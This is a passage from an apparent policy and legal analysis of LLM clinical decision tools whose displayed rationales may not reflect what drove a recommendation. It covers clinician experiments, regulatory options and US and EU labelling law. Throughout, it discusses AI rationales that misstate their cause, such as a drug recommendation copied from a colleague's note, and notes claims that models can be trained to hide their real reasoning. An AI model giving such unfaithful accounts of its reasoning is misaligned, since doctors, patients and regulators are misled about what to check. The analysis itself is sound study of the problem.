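A clinician trial of faithfulness would need to pair the same wrong recommendation with two equally long and well-written rationales, one that names the fact that drove the output and one that omits it. The result would probably depend on the fact. Naming the colleague's note in the drug A case would prompt a doctor to check. If a wrong recommendation came from an unremarkable laboratory value, naming that value might not arouse suspicion, and the faithful rationale could mislead doctors as much as the unfaithful one.

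### Displays that may help

One promising option is to show arguments both for and against a recommendation. In the experiment with science problems, people who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, 46.9% compared with 54.2% for the answer alone, and still accepted more of the right ones. The benefit was clearest among people who thought they might be able to solve the problem given time. Their judgements were right 64% of the time with both sides and 47% with only the answer. These people may be closest to a doctor who knows the subject but is unsure about the case. But these subgroups were small, and even the overall drop of about 7 points in accepted errors could be due to chance.

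Arguments for and against a recommendation can also be useful when they don't reveal what caused it. For drug A, the argument against might mention the patient's allergy. This would give the doctor a reason to question the recommendation and might prevent a dangerous prescription, even if neither side mentioned the colleague's note.

The FDA prefers a list of options to a single recommendation, but a list may affect clinicians differently than a rationale does. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who saw five possible diagnoses agreed with a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time, more than twice as often as the other groups agreed with a wrong diagnosis. The researchers suggest that a list of five seems complete, so readers stop looking for alternatives. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, and the radiologists might have made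 some of the same mistakes unaided. The list group also scored highest on the cases where GPT-4 performed the same in every format. Still, regulators should not assume that a longer list makes clinicians more critical.

Sources may help if clinicians can check them. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues on general-knowledge questions. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. But sources can also make a tool look more reliable than it is. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked three physicians to judge LLM answers to 315 cases. One LLM visibly searched guidelines and used other tools. It was right only 35% of the time, but the physicians preferred its reasoning in 84% of cases, most often because it cited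 guidelines or other literature.

In every case, the physicians had to rank three LLMs' answers by how readily they would adopt them. They ranked 24% of one LLM's wrong answers first. Yan and colleagues treat this as over-reliance, but the figure is hard to interpret because one answer had to come first even if all three were wrong.

Researchers can track people's eye movements to find out whether they check an explanation. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* argues that neither reported trust nor the final decision can show whether someone rechecked the original evidence. Two radiologists may both accept a correct finding, one after inspecting the X-ray again and the other after glancing at a box. Only the first would be likely to catch a mistake next time. The study's chest X-ray evidence suggests that explanations encourage this checking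 when readers can verify them against the image. Such checking would not help with the drug A rationale, since both facts it cites are in the record.

Clinicians who record their own judgement before seeing the software's advice have something to compare it with, which may protect them from wrong advice. But the delay may also make them ignore good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly helped when they saw them afterwards.

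Clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to choosing a display. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 22 general practitioners explanations as decision trees, flowcharts, tables and highlighted text. The GPs trusted highlighted text most, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy. Accuracy was above 95% even when the AI was less reliable, so no format could have improved it much.

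Clinicians can also place less trust in a tool that helps them more. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that clinicians had slightly less trust in a tool with feature scores than in a standard clinical score, although the AI support improved their accuracy. A developer who chose the display with the highest trust rating could have picked the one that helped accuracy less.

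### What vignettes leave out

Most of these experiments used vignettes, which could underestimate the harm from omissions in a rationale. The descriptions in the radiology experiment averaged 55 words, short enough for a reader to notice what a rationale leaves out. In a hospital, the decisive fact may be in one of hundreds of notes, and the clinician may be relying on the rationale to find what matters. This difficulty makes an unfaithful rationale dangerous in the drug A case.

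These studies could also overestimate the harm from wrong advice. The software was wrong in half of the cases for one group in Pakistan, in 30% of the later mammograms and in a quarter of the cases with boxes or typical images. A product with error rates that high might not stay in use for long. But clinicians may become less watchful when mistakes are rare, so they would not necessarily catch a larger share of them. An experiment lasting an hour or two cannot show how people behave after a year with the same tool.

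Real decisions also have consequences and deadlines that are hard to reproduce in an experiment. A doctor might check more carefully when a patient could be harmed, or less carefully at the end of a night shift. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that most randomised evidence on LLM support comes from static vignettes or structured tasks. Its own experiment was more realistic because suggestions arrived while the physician was still gathering information, but the consultations were simulated and involved no real patients.

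Few studies measure the effects on patients' health. Strong and colleagues found 26 studies of AI support for treatment decisions and planning, but only four measured patients' clinical outcomes. Many errors in diagnosis would not change the treatment, while a single missed allergy could be fatal, so a loss of accuracy in a vignette is weak evidence of how many patients would be harmed.

One trial in real care is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by those who did not. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. They regard this as compelling evidence that physicians were not simply adopting what the chatbot wrote.

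The evidence is weaker than that. If the chatbot's assessments usually matched what physicians would have concluded anyway, copying them would barely change the notes. Comparing whole sets of notes could also miss a few cases in which a physician accepted a serious error. To find those, researchers would need to identify the cases where the chatbot was wrong and check what the physicians did next.

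## Should regulators require explanations at all?

If displayed reasons are an unreliable safeguard, regulators could stop relying on them. Some writers on medical AI favor this and would base approval on performance alone. Others would require models simple enough for people to follow, or explanations that let patients and doctors question a decision. Regulators could also require evidence that a doctor can check, with no claim about how the software reached its answer. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time.

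For tools built on LLMs, the best policy seems to be to require proof of performance and checkable evidence. A general duty to explain would mostly produce more untested rationales.

### Judging performance alone

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made the best-known argument against requiring explanations. Blackman and Veerapen quote his view that "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque" decisions are common in medicine. Doctors prescribe lithium to stabilise mood because trials show that it works, although nobody fully knows how. On this view, a regulator that rejects the more accurate of two tools because it is harder to explain will cause avoidable illness and deaths.

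In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues add that explanations can do harm. Developers often explain an opaque model by fitting a simpler one to imitate its outputs. The simpler model's reasons may not be the real ones, so users gain only "ersatz understanding". Changing a few pixels in a scan can also produce a very different explanation. They urge regulators to look at how a device performs with its intended users, and to put more emphasis on clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices.

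Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made a related argument in the same year. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) describes them as accepting that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour, but finding them little use for one patient's result, because users often cannot tell whether an explanation makes sense and fall back on intuition.

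The same worry applies at least as strongly to LLMs, because developers fit an imitation model to the original model's outputs, while an LLM's rationale may have no such constraint. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, extend the emphasis on results to generative AI, asking whether it measurably improves diagnosis, safety, equity and patient outcomes in real care.

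### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

The comparison with drugs supports requiring clinical trials more than it supports accepting opaque AI. Babic and colleagues point out that doctors may know little about a drug's trials but trust it because the FDA approved it. But they also report that the FDA had cleared most AI devices through a route that usually requires no clinical trials. Exempt software does not get even that review. If regulators took the comparison seriously, they would demand much more evidence than they do now.

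The results of drug trials also tend to apply more reliably to new settings than those of AI tests. Blackman and Veerapen quote a critic's example of a model for detecting eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many images at a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting.

A more basic difference is that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows why this patient is getting it, even without knowing how it acts on the brain. If the patient is very unlike the people in the trials, the doctor can reconsider. With drug A, the doctor may understand how the antibiotic kills bacteria but doesn't know why the software recommended it.

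Blackman and Veerapen reply that a doctor can compare the patient with the people in an opaque model's training data. That would help if the patient were unusually old, but it would not reveal that the tool had copied a colleague's note.

### When the doctor and the tool disagree

A doctor cannot tell from a tool's average performance when to override it for a particular patient. Suppose a tool answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 90% of patients, a doctor answers it correctly for 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated.

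| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 72% | 18% |
| Tool wrong | 8% | 2% |

The doctor and the tool disagree about 26% of patients, and the tool is right about most of those. A doctor who knows only the averages should always defer to the tool, and will be right 90% of the time. Also recognising the 8% of cases in which only the tool is wrong would raise that to 98%.

In *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) argue that explanations help doctors resolve such disagreements. They expect this to work mainly for systematic errors, such as poor predictions for a type of patient missing from the training data, and much less for random ones. An explanation could therefore recover some of those 8 points. But a misleading one could lead the doctor to reject the tool when it is right, and the trials described earlier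 do not show that displayed reasons reliably help doctors tell when the tool is right.

Babic and colleagues suggest letting users change the inputs and ask for new outputs, which would amount to an ablation test at the bedside. A doctor could remove the colleague's note and see the recommendation change, but would first have to suspect that the note had influenced it.

London also disputes the usual lesson of the pneumonia model that rated asthmatic patients as low risk. In the passage that Blackman and Veerapen quote, he argues that the model was not biased if its purpose was to predict deaths under standard care, and that the mistake was to treat its predictions as a guide to who needed that care. This is a good reason to test a tool on the decision it will inform. However, the researchers noticed the problem because they could read the rule, and testing would have exposed it only if someone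 had thought to run the right test.

### Requiring models that people can follow

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, agrees that after-the-fact explanations are untrustworthy but would replace opaque models with ones whose displayed reasons are the calculation itself, like the points scores described earlier. An explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model perfectly, people could use the explanation and discard the model. Even if the explanation is right 90% of the time, the user doesn't know which 10% is wrong.

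Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, especially for data with meaningful variables such as age or test results. The main example is COMPAS, a commercial score used in criminal justice to predict reoffending. It uses more than 130 factors, but a three-rule model based on age, sex and past offences was about equally accurate in data from one Florida county. The extra factors also create more chances for error. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one mistake. In medicine, Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke model that matched the most accurate algorithms and was as easy to read as a conventional clinical score.

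Blackman and Veerapen object that interpretable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best of them cannot be more accurate than the best model overall. This is true of the best possible models, but not necessarily of the ones developers build. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, where the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable models helped the team find problems in the data, and correcting those problems improved the predictions significantly.

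Interpretability is harder to achieve with scans and free text. Babic and colleagues accept that simple models can do well on structured records, but expect them to be less accurate on images and genetic sequences. Rudin thinks developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. Barez and colleagues report that LLMs with fewer internal connections are easier to analyse but less capable. Making them large enough to match current models is impractical for now.

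Rudin proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require developers of opaque models to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task.

Both rules need a fair comparison, and the drug A example shows how a comparison could be unfair. The LLM can score well by copying what colleagues prescribed. An interpretable model that used only the patient's condition might look less accurate, even though only its recommendation would be independent of those prescriptions.

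Some decisions may justify an interpretable model even if it is less accurate. Babic and colleagues make this exception for software that decides which patients get a limited number of dialysis machines, because fairness requires clear rules set in advance.

### Consent, accountability and the right to object

Amann and colleagues conclude that leaving out explanations threatens core values in medicine. They want patients to understand roughly how a tool works and which factors it weighs. A system designed to maximise survival, for example, may give poor advice to someone who cares more about avoiding suffering.

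Blackman and Veerapen reply that informed consent does not depend on knowing the mechanism. Patients can already consent to treatment for idiopathic illnesses, which have no known cause. A doctor who combines an opaque tool's output with other evidence can also explain their own reasons for a treatment. This seems right for drug A, since the patient mainly needs to hear about its benefits, risks and alternatives.

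An unfaithful explanation can still undermine consent. Suppose software recommends a treatment and cites the patient's wish to avoid suffering, although that wish had no effect on the recommendation. The patient may agree to the treatment because they believe the software took their wishes into account.

Explanations that misstate the cause of a recommendation also weaken accountability. If drug A harms the patient because the colleague missed an allergy, an investigator who trusts the rationale will examine how the tool weighed the hospital stay and the earlier antibiotics, and could miss both the colleague's mistake and the tool's tendency to repeat such mistakes. Babic and colleagues warn that after-the-fact explanations can obscure the source of an error in this way. A patient who wants to contest a decision has the same difficulty, as the triage example showed.

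These aims therefore support a duty to give faithful explanations, but not a duty to give explanations of unknown accuracy.

Cinà and colleagues make a more modest case for explanations. They see no need to choose between explanations and careful evaluation, and suggest explanations could help developers discard implausible models before an expensive trial. They also think explanations are more useful for health records than for images, because with records a doctor can judge, for example, whether a patient's glucose level is relevant.

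They do not think the methods are mature enough for regulators to strictly require them. Regulators could instead let developers choose a method and ask them to justify the choice. For an LLM-based tool, "we asked the model for its reasons" would be a weak justification.

### Evidence without a claim about reasoning

Software could show patient facts and sources that support a recommendation without claiming that this evidence produced it. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) reports the view that health professionals care more about using information from trustworthy sources than about fully understanding how a system generated it. Barez and colleagues describe a similar argument about LLMs, in which a model might reach the right diagnosis by copying similar training examples and then explain it with textbook knowledge. The explanation would be unfaithful but could still help a doctor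 verify the diagnosis.

This approach is also practical, because a regulator can check quotations and guideline citations without measuring faithfulness.

Doctors may still mistake the evidence for the tool's reasoning. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people usually said that arguments written by a different LLM had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. A notice such as "these facts support the recommendation but may not have produced it" might reduce the confusion, but the clinician experiments described earlier did not test one, and doctors could easily stop noticing a line that appears on every screen. Barez and colleagues also warn that this use of explanations can encourage too much trust and hide systematic errors.

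The LLM would also still select which facts the doctor sees. A fixed list could limit that problem. For antibiotics, the screen might always show allergies, kidney function and current medicines, whatever the tool recommends. In the drug A case, the list should show that the patient is already taking the drug, along with any recorded allergy. The doctor would then learn about the colleague's decision even if nobody had established that it caused the recommendation.

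### Are doctors' own reasons any better?

Like an AI tool's explanation, a doctor's stated reason for a decision may not be its actual cause. Barez and colleagues cite a 1977 paper by Nisbett and Wilson as evidence. Advice can still be good without perfect self-knowledge. Hospitals rely on specialists because of their training and results, so rejecting a tool merely because its explanations are imperfect would be a double standard.

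Barez and colleagues nevertheless defend a higher standard for LLMs than for people. They argue that people's statements in critical fields can be checked against evidence such as official documents. They also argue that training can teach a model to hide its real reasoning, which people are not normally trained to do. They add that a model can be inspected at will without the legal and moral objections to inspecting a person's thoughts.

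The argument about documents is weak here, because a doctor can check the drug A rationale against the record as easily as she can check a specialist's letter. The argument about inspection is much stronger, because a tester can delete the colleague's note and run the tool again, but nobody can make a specialist forget having read it. A regulator can therefore reasonably ask for evidence about software that it could never get about a doctor.

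The comparison also leaves out differences in scale and in what follow-up questions can reveal. A specialist who copies colleagues affects only their own patients, but a tool that does the same affects patients in every hospital that uses it. When asked why they recommended drug A, a specialist can often recall seeing that the patient was already on it. An LLM asked the same question generates another answer, which may be no more faithful than its original rationale.

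### What each policy would mean for drug A

| Policy | What the regulator would do | Would the doctor learn about the note? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance alone | Require a trial of doctors' prescribing with the tool, and leave the rationale optional | No, unless the doctor can rerun the tool without the note |
| Interpretable models | Block the LLM if a readable model chooses antibiotics equally well | The note could not affect the readable model unless it was a listed input |
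| Explanations | Require reasons for every recommendation | Only if the regulator also requires the reasons to be faithful |
| Checkable evidence | Require accurate patient facts and sources, with a notice that they may not have driven the output | Not necessarily, but a fixed list of current medicines would reveal the colleague's choice |

The tool might well pass a trial, and it would satisfy a simple duty to explain without any changes, because it already displays reasons.

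Regulators can combine these policies and vary them with the stakes. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a systematic review, found that some authors would require more explanation for decisions with greater ethical consequences, and less when patients have no good alternative to the tool. An interpretable model makes sense for rationing and for risk scores based on a few test results. For an LLM that reads clinical notes, a regulator could require a trial and a fixed list of checkable facts without waiting for a reliable test of faithfulness. The developer could still tell doctors why the tool recommended drug A, but should have evidence for that explanation, because it is a factual claim about the product.

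## Should an unfaithful rationale count as misleading labelling?

An unfaithful rationale should count as misleading labelling when the developer presents it as the reason for the recommendation without good evidence that it is. It usually should not count when the developer presents the same facts only as medical support for the recommendation. Current law comes close to this result for wording that developers write themselves, such as headings and brochures. It is unclear whether US labelling law covers the sentences an LLM generates for each patient, and that law does not cover software that falls outside the legal definition of a device.

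US law prohibits the sale of misbranded devices, which include devices whose labelling is false or misleading. FDA's *Labeling Requirements* sets out the relevant parts of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. To apply them to the drug A tool, the FDA would have to show that the on-screen text is labelling and that what it states or omits makes it false or misleading.

### Is text on the screen labelling?

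Section 201(m) defines labelling as all labels and other "written, printed, or graphic matter" on a product or accompanying it. The law professor Sara Gerke (2023) explains in *"Nutrition Facts Labels" for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices* that stand-alone software usually has no physical label, so its label appears electronically, for example when a clinician logs in. Labelling also includes brochures, instruction books and material that joins a device after shipment. A rationale therefore doesn't fall outside the definition merely because an LLM writes it months after the hospital bought the software.

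The question is easy to answer for the developer's standing claims. A statement in a brochure or the instructions that the tool "shows its reasoning" is labelling, and a permanent heading on the screen probably is too. In guidance on product communications, the FDA (2018) warns that a company can face enforcement over a false or misleading communication even if that communication is consistent with the product's required labelling.

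Sentences that a device generates are harder to classify. A digital thermometer displays "38.5°C" on its own surface, but people would normally call a wrong reading a fault in the thermometer, not in its labelling. If every output were labelling, one wrong recommendation could make a device misbranded, because a device is misbranded if its labelling is false or misleading "in any particular".

Whether a sentence counts as labelling could depend on what it describes. "Give drug A" is advice about a patient, but "Recommended because of a recent hospital stay" is also a statement about the software, and labelling normally describes the product. *Kordel v. United States* (1948) gives this approach some support. The Supreme Court held that pamphlets shipped separately from a drug still accompanied it because they supplemented or explained it. A rationale arguably explains the software in the same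 way, though a court could decide that the software's output is part of the product and does not accompany it.

The FDA's draft *Regulatory Considerations for Prescription Drug Use-Related Software* (2023) treats the output of software distributed by drug companies as a type of prescription drug labelling. This includes screen displays, "whether static or dynamic". If drug A's manufacturer distributed the tool, the rationale would therefore be labelling for drug A. The draft does not apply to independent developers, even if they intend their software for use with that drug.

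The draft suggests that the FDA would accept on-screen text as written matter even if it changes. But that text accompanies a drug, whereas a CDS tool's rationale would have to accompany the software that produced it. Companies objected even to the drug policy. *Following a 2018 draft framework, FDA unveils long-awaited PDURS draft guidance* (DiAngelo, 2023) reports that commenters on the earlier framework thought the FDA was classifying software output as labelling only because both accompany a drug. *Stakeholders concerned with FDA's definition of labeling in PDURS guidance* (Craven, 2023) reports that many commenters on the 2023 draft wanted a risk-based approach.

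Labelling procedures are also hard to apply to generated text. Under the draft, a drug company must send the FDA any output that counts as promotional labelling when the company first distributes it, and again when the output changes, but an LLM can write a new rationale for every patient. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) adds that treating output as labelling exposes drug companies to enforcement under several laws, including the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government payment.

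The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices weakly suggests that a rationale shown in the user interface is not labelling. Mondaq's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* reproduces a table from the draft in which developers describe the user interface in one part of their submission and the labelling in another. The table is a guide to filing documents, so it is poor evidence of what the statute means.

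### When true facts create a false impression

Under section 502(a), a device is misbranded if its labelling is false or misleading in any particular. Gerke explains that a literally true statement can still be misleading because of ambiguity, misdirection or missing information.

Under FDA rules, a company can misbrand a device by using its genuine registration number to create an impression of official approval. Similarly, the drug A rationale cites two true facts in a way that may create a false impression of what produced the recommendation.

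Under section 201(n), the FDA and the courts must consider what labelling suggests through its design as well as its words. An arrow from "recent hospital stay" to "drug A" could therefore count as a causal claim even if the text doesn't include one. A heat map legend that reads "areas that influenced the result" is an explicit causal claim.

A developer's sincere belief in the rationale would not be a defence to misbranding, because section 502(a) depends on whether the labelling is false or misleading. That belief could still affect how the FDA responds. Gerke lists warning letters, recalls and injunctions among the civil measures, with criminal penalties in severe cases. Sincerity helps the developer more under Criterion 4, which concerns what the developer intends the software to do.

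### What the labelling leaves out

Under section 201(n), labelling can also mislead by omitting material facts. These include facts that are material in light of what the labelling represents, and facts that are material to the consequences of using the product as directed or as people customarily use it.

The clinician looking at drug A does not know that the colleague's note drove this recommendation, or that the tool's rationales sometimes omit what drove its recommendations. The developer could put only the second fact in the instructions, since it cannot know in advance what each patient's record will contain. The omission argument is therefore strongest against a developer that promotes the tool's reasons without disclosing that they can be wrong, or that nobody has tested them.

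A tool's tendency to omit the deciding fact from its explanations is plainly material if the manufacturer promises in the instructions that doctors will see why the tool chose a drug. It is less clearly material if the manufacturer promises only supporting evidence.

Under the part of section 201(n) about consequences, an omission can make labelling misleading even if the developer promised nothing. Suppose doctors customarily treat the tool as an independent second opinion once they have checked its rationale. The missing information could then lead them to repeat a colleague's mistake, as in the missed-allergy example. Telling doctors not to use the rationale this way might not protect the developer, because customary use counts too. But the FDA would need evidence that the omission matters in practice, and the clinician experiments described earlier did not compare faithful rationales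 with unfaithful ones.

Better labelling standards could settle some of this in advance. Gerke proposes eleven types of information for every AI device's label. One is the type of model, which would help users understand whether they can review the basis for the device's recommendations. None specifically covers whether displayed reasons are faithful, although a developer could disclose that under limitations and warnings. Gerke's later article, *A Comprehensive Labeling Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)-Based Medical Devices* (2025), also proposes labelling requirements for AI-generated content.

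### Software outside misbranding law

Section 502 covers drugs and devices. Non-device CDS is neither, and Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that such software does not have to meet the FDA's device requirements before or after it goes on sale. A rationale can therefore help exempt a tool from the law that would have penalised the rationale for being misleading. The FDA could reply that an unfaithful rationale fails Criterion 4, so the tool was a device all along, but this works only if the "basis" for a recommendation means what caused it.

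Device rules probably still cover the drug A tool, because software that gives a single recommendation is a device even if the FDA chooses not to enforce those rules against it. A misleading rationale would be a good reason for the FDA to reconsider that choice.

For exempt tools, the main alternatives are the Federal Trade Commission Act and state consumer law. The federal act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. Under its long-standing policy, the commission treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. It judges a claim aimed at doctors by how doctors would understand it. It also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it.

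These rules work well for standing claims about a product. A developer that advertised "see why the AI decided" would need a basis for that claim, whether or not the words counted as labelling, and an LLM's own account of its reasons would be a poor basis. The rules are harder to apply to a sentence that the software generates for one patient long after the sale.

### What Texas did about accuracy claims

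A 2024 settlement shows how state law can reach clinical AI. The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) announced an agreement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that was receiving real-time patient data from at least four major Texas hospitals. The company's software helps staff summarise records and draft clinical notes, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024). The attorney general alleged that Pieces had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act by making false and misleading statements about its software's accuracy and safety.

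Pieces advertised an error rate below 1 in 100,000, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Generative AI Healthcare Company Settles with Texas AG over Product Safety*. If errors occur independently, a developer would need about 300,000 consecutive error-free outputs to be 95% confident that the true rate was that low.

Under the agreement, Pieces must disclose any known risk of error in its marketing, and explain what its metrics mean and how it calculates them. These disclosures must be clear and conspicuous, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate. Healthcare Dive reports that the company said the agreement was not a financial settlement. The company also accused the attorney general's office of misrepresenting the agreement, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate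 generative AI advertising*. The agreement does not establish that the company's claims were false.

The case was about accuracy, so it is not a precedent for rationales. But similar terms could require a developer that advertised "95% faithful explanations" to disclose what it counted as faithful and how it had measured that. The claim "shows its reasoning" is harder to challenge because it has no number attached, and a developer could argue that it only loosely describes the display.

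### Article 7 in the European Union

Article 7 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation prohibits text, names, pictures and signs that may mislead users or patients about a device's intended purpose, safety or performance. This includes stating or falsely implying that a device has functions or properties it lacks, and failing to disclose a likely risk. The article applies to labelling, instructions and advertising. It would cover the drug A tool even if the tool were exempt in the US.

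A developer that says its tool shows why it made each recommendation is claiming a property that the tool sometimes lacks, as the edited records show. The developer could reply that one failure proves little, since a pregnancy test detects pregnancy even though it is sometimes wrong. That reply is reasonable if the developer has measured the failures and found them rare, but a developer that has never measured them cannot honestly make it.

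The developer could also argue that a claim about reasoning is not a claim about performance, which the Regulation defines as achieving the manufacturer's stated purpose. This argument fails if that purpose includes explaining recommendations. If the purpose doesn't include this, a regulator could still answer that a false account of where a recommendation came from affects safety, because it changes what doctors check.

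As in the US, the prohibition covers a fixed heading or brochure more clearly than a sentence an LLM writes on the ward. The duty to disclose likely risks could partly fill that gap, because it would apply to a known tendency to omit decisive facts even if Article 7 did not cover each generated sentence.

### The case for liability

Developers display rationales to give clinicians a reason to rely on a recommendation, and under Criterion 4 a rationale may also keep a tool outside device regulation. A developer that benefits in both ways has a weak case for calling the rationale harmless background if it turns out to be false. The developer could argue that it meant only to show supporting evidence, but then the screen should make that clear.

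Labelling law is most useful for claims that buyers cannot check, and a doctor cannot check what drove the output. The developer can test what drives the output once for all its customers, which is much cheaper than having every hospital do it.

### Objections from measurement and incentives

The ablation tests showed that faithfulness is hard to measure, but a regulator doesn't need an overall score to prove that one causal claim is false. For example, a tester could run each version of the drug A record 50 times.

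| Record given to the tool | Runs recommending drug A |
|---|---|
| Complete | 48 of 50 |
| Both cited facts deleted | 47 of 50 |
| Colleague's note deleted | 2 of 50 |

Chance could not plausibly explain the fall from 48 to 2, so it is strong evidence about one recommendation, although the tester would still have to check that the cited facts did not appear elsewhere in the record. A regulator would again face the measurement problem when deciding how often such results must occur before "shows its reasoning" misleadingly describes the whole product.

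A sound medical reason can help a doctor even if it did not cause the recommendation. That is a good argument for letting developers display the reason, but not for letting them present it as the cause.

Liability could also lead some developers to remove explanation panels if it applies only to tools that display reasons. How much this would harm patients is uncertain, because explanations helped clinicians in some experiments and made little difference in others. Changing a heading is easier than removing a panel, so more developers may choose vaguer wording instead. They could replace "why" with "clinical considerations" even on tools that can report their reasons accurately, and doctors would lose useful information. Regulators could reduce that risk by protecting developers that test a causal claim carefully and disclose the failures they find.

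### The free-speech objection

Barbara Evans, a law professor, argues that the FDA's 2022 guidance on CDS regulated the content of doctors' professional speech, because doctors use information from these tools to advise patients. In the article summarised in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law*, she concludes that Congress appears to have given the FDA as much power over CDS as the First Amendment allows. She has also made the free-speech argument in a formal petition to the FDA, according to Citeline's *CDS Final Guidance Infringes On Free Speech, Professor Says*.

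The argument is strongest against rules that limit the medical information doctors can receive, but a ban on false headings would leave all the information on the screen. Evans also wants the medical profession to decide which sources of evidence are appropriate, and doctors cannot do that properly if they are given the wrong source for a tool's advice.

Manufacturers have speech rights. *WLF sees First Amendment issues in US FDA draft off-label guidance* (McCarty, 2024) reports that the Washington Legal Foundation accused the FDA of disregarding those rights in its guidance on unapproved uses. But under a test the Supreme Court set in 1980, the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. A rationale delivered as part of the product is harder to classify as commercial speech than a brochure, and a court might give it more protection.

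Rules that require companies to disclose information may be more vulnerable to legal challenge. Sullivan (2023), in *Perspective*, describes the physician Jerry Avorn's concern that companies could use recent rulings to resist publicising unfavourable facts about medicines. Courts are more willing to uphold required disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial, and a faithfulness score based on disputed methods might not qualify. A required statement such as "We have not tested whether these reasons affected the recommendation" would be much easier to defend.

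### A rule based on the claim

A reasonable compromise would treat an unfaithful rationale as misleading when three conditions hold:

- The display or the marketing claims that the rationale shows what drove the recommendation.
- The developer knew that the claim was unreliable, or should have tested it.
- The claim would mislead a substantial share of the intended clinicians in a way that could affect their decisions.

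A standard that requires knowledge is narrower than section 502(a), which does not require it. The FDA could adopt this standard as a policy on when to act, but could not present it as the full meaning of the statute.

If only actual knowledge counted, developers would have another reason not to test. The words "should have tested" remove that reason. A developer would need evidence for any causal claim it makes, but would not need to run faithfulness tests if it presents only medical support. For an LLM-based tool, the published hint tests already give the developer a reason to test.

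A regulator could test whether the wording misleads clinicians by showing 100 doctors the drug A screen and asking whether the tool relied on the hospital stay. Another 100 would answer the same question after seeing the same facts under the heading "Supporting evidence". If 70 in the first group and 30 in the second answered yes, the wording would account for a difference of about 40 percentage points. Without the second group, the regulator might blame the wording for an assumption that doctors make about any AI output.

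### Three captions for drug A

Suppose the screen lists the hospital stay and the earlier antibiotics under one of three captions.

| Caption | Claim about the software | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Why the software recommended drug A" | These facts drove the recommendation | Misleading, unless careful testing supported the claim |
| "Rationale" | Unclear | Depends on how doctors understand it |
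| "Evidence that supports drug A" | None | Usually not misleading about the software |

The caption beginning with "why" is false for this patient. If the developer had tested the tool on many realistic records, found that such failures were rare and disclosed them, this failure would be a malfunction under the rule. Under a strict reading of section 502(a), the false caption might still be misbranding if the text is labelling.

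"Rationale" is the difficult case because the word is ambiguous. The way high school graduates read another LLM's arguments in Palod and colleagues' experiment suggests that many people will take a neutral heading as a causal claim, though doctors may be more sceptical. A developer that chooses an ambiguous word should bear the risk that doctors will misread it, since ambiguity can itself mislead.

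The label "Evidence that supports drug A" is accurate, but the display could still be misleading because of claims made elsewhere. If the brochure promises that doctors will "see how the AI thinks", they may take the listed evidence as the tool's actual reasons for its recommendation. The panel could also mislead them about the patient. If the record contains an allergy to drug A and the panel lists only facts in the drug's favour, a doctor may assume that the tool found nothing against it. That omission is dangerous whether or not the listed facts caused the recommendation.

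Even the accurate caption would not tell the doctor about the colleague's note. Labelling law can stop a developer from making false claims about the tool's reasons, but it can't enable the tool to report the real ones.

### Would a disclaimer cure the fault?

A disclaimer is unlikely to help if it contradicts the heading above it, because a busy doctor may read only the heading. For example, a panel might be headed "Why the software recommended drug A", with small print below stating that the reasons may not reflect how the software reached its recommendation.

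The FDA has recognised a similar problem with another kind of disclaimer. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports the FDA's view that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an output less directive. Innolitics explains that the agency would judge the output's substance. These comments, from the August 2026 discussion paper, concern how risky a function is. They do not decide a labelling case, but the same reasoning would apply to one.

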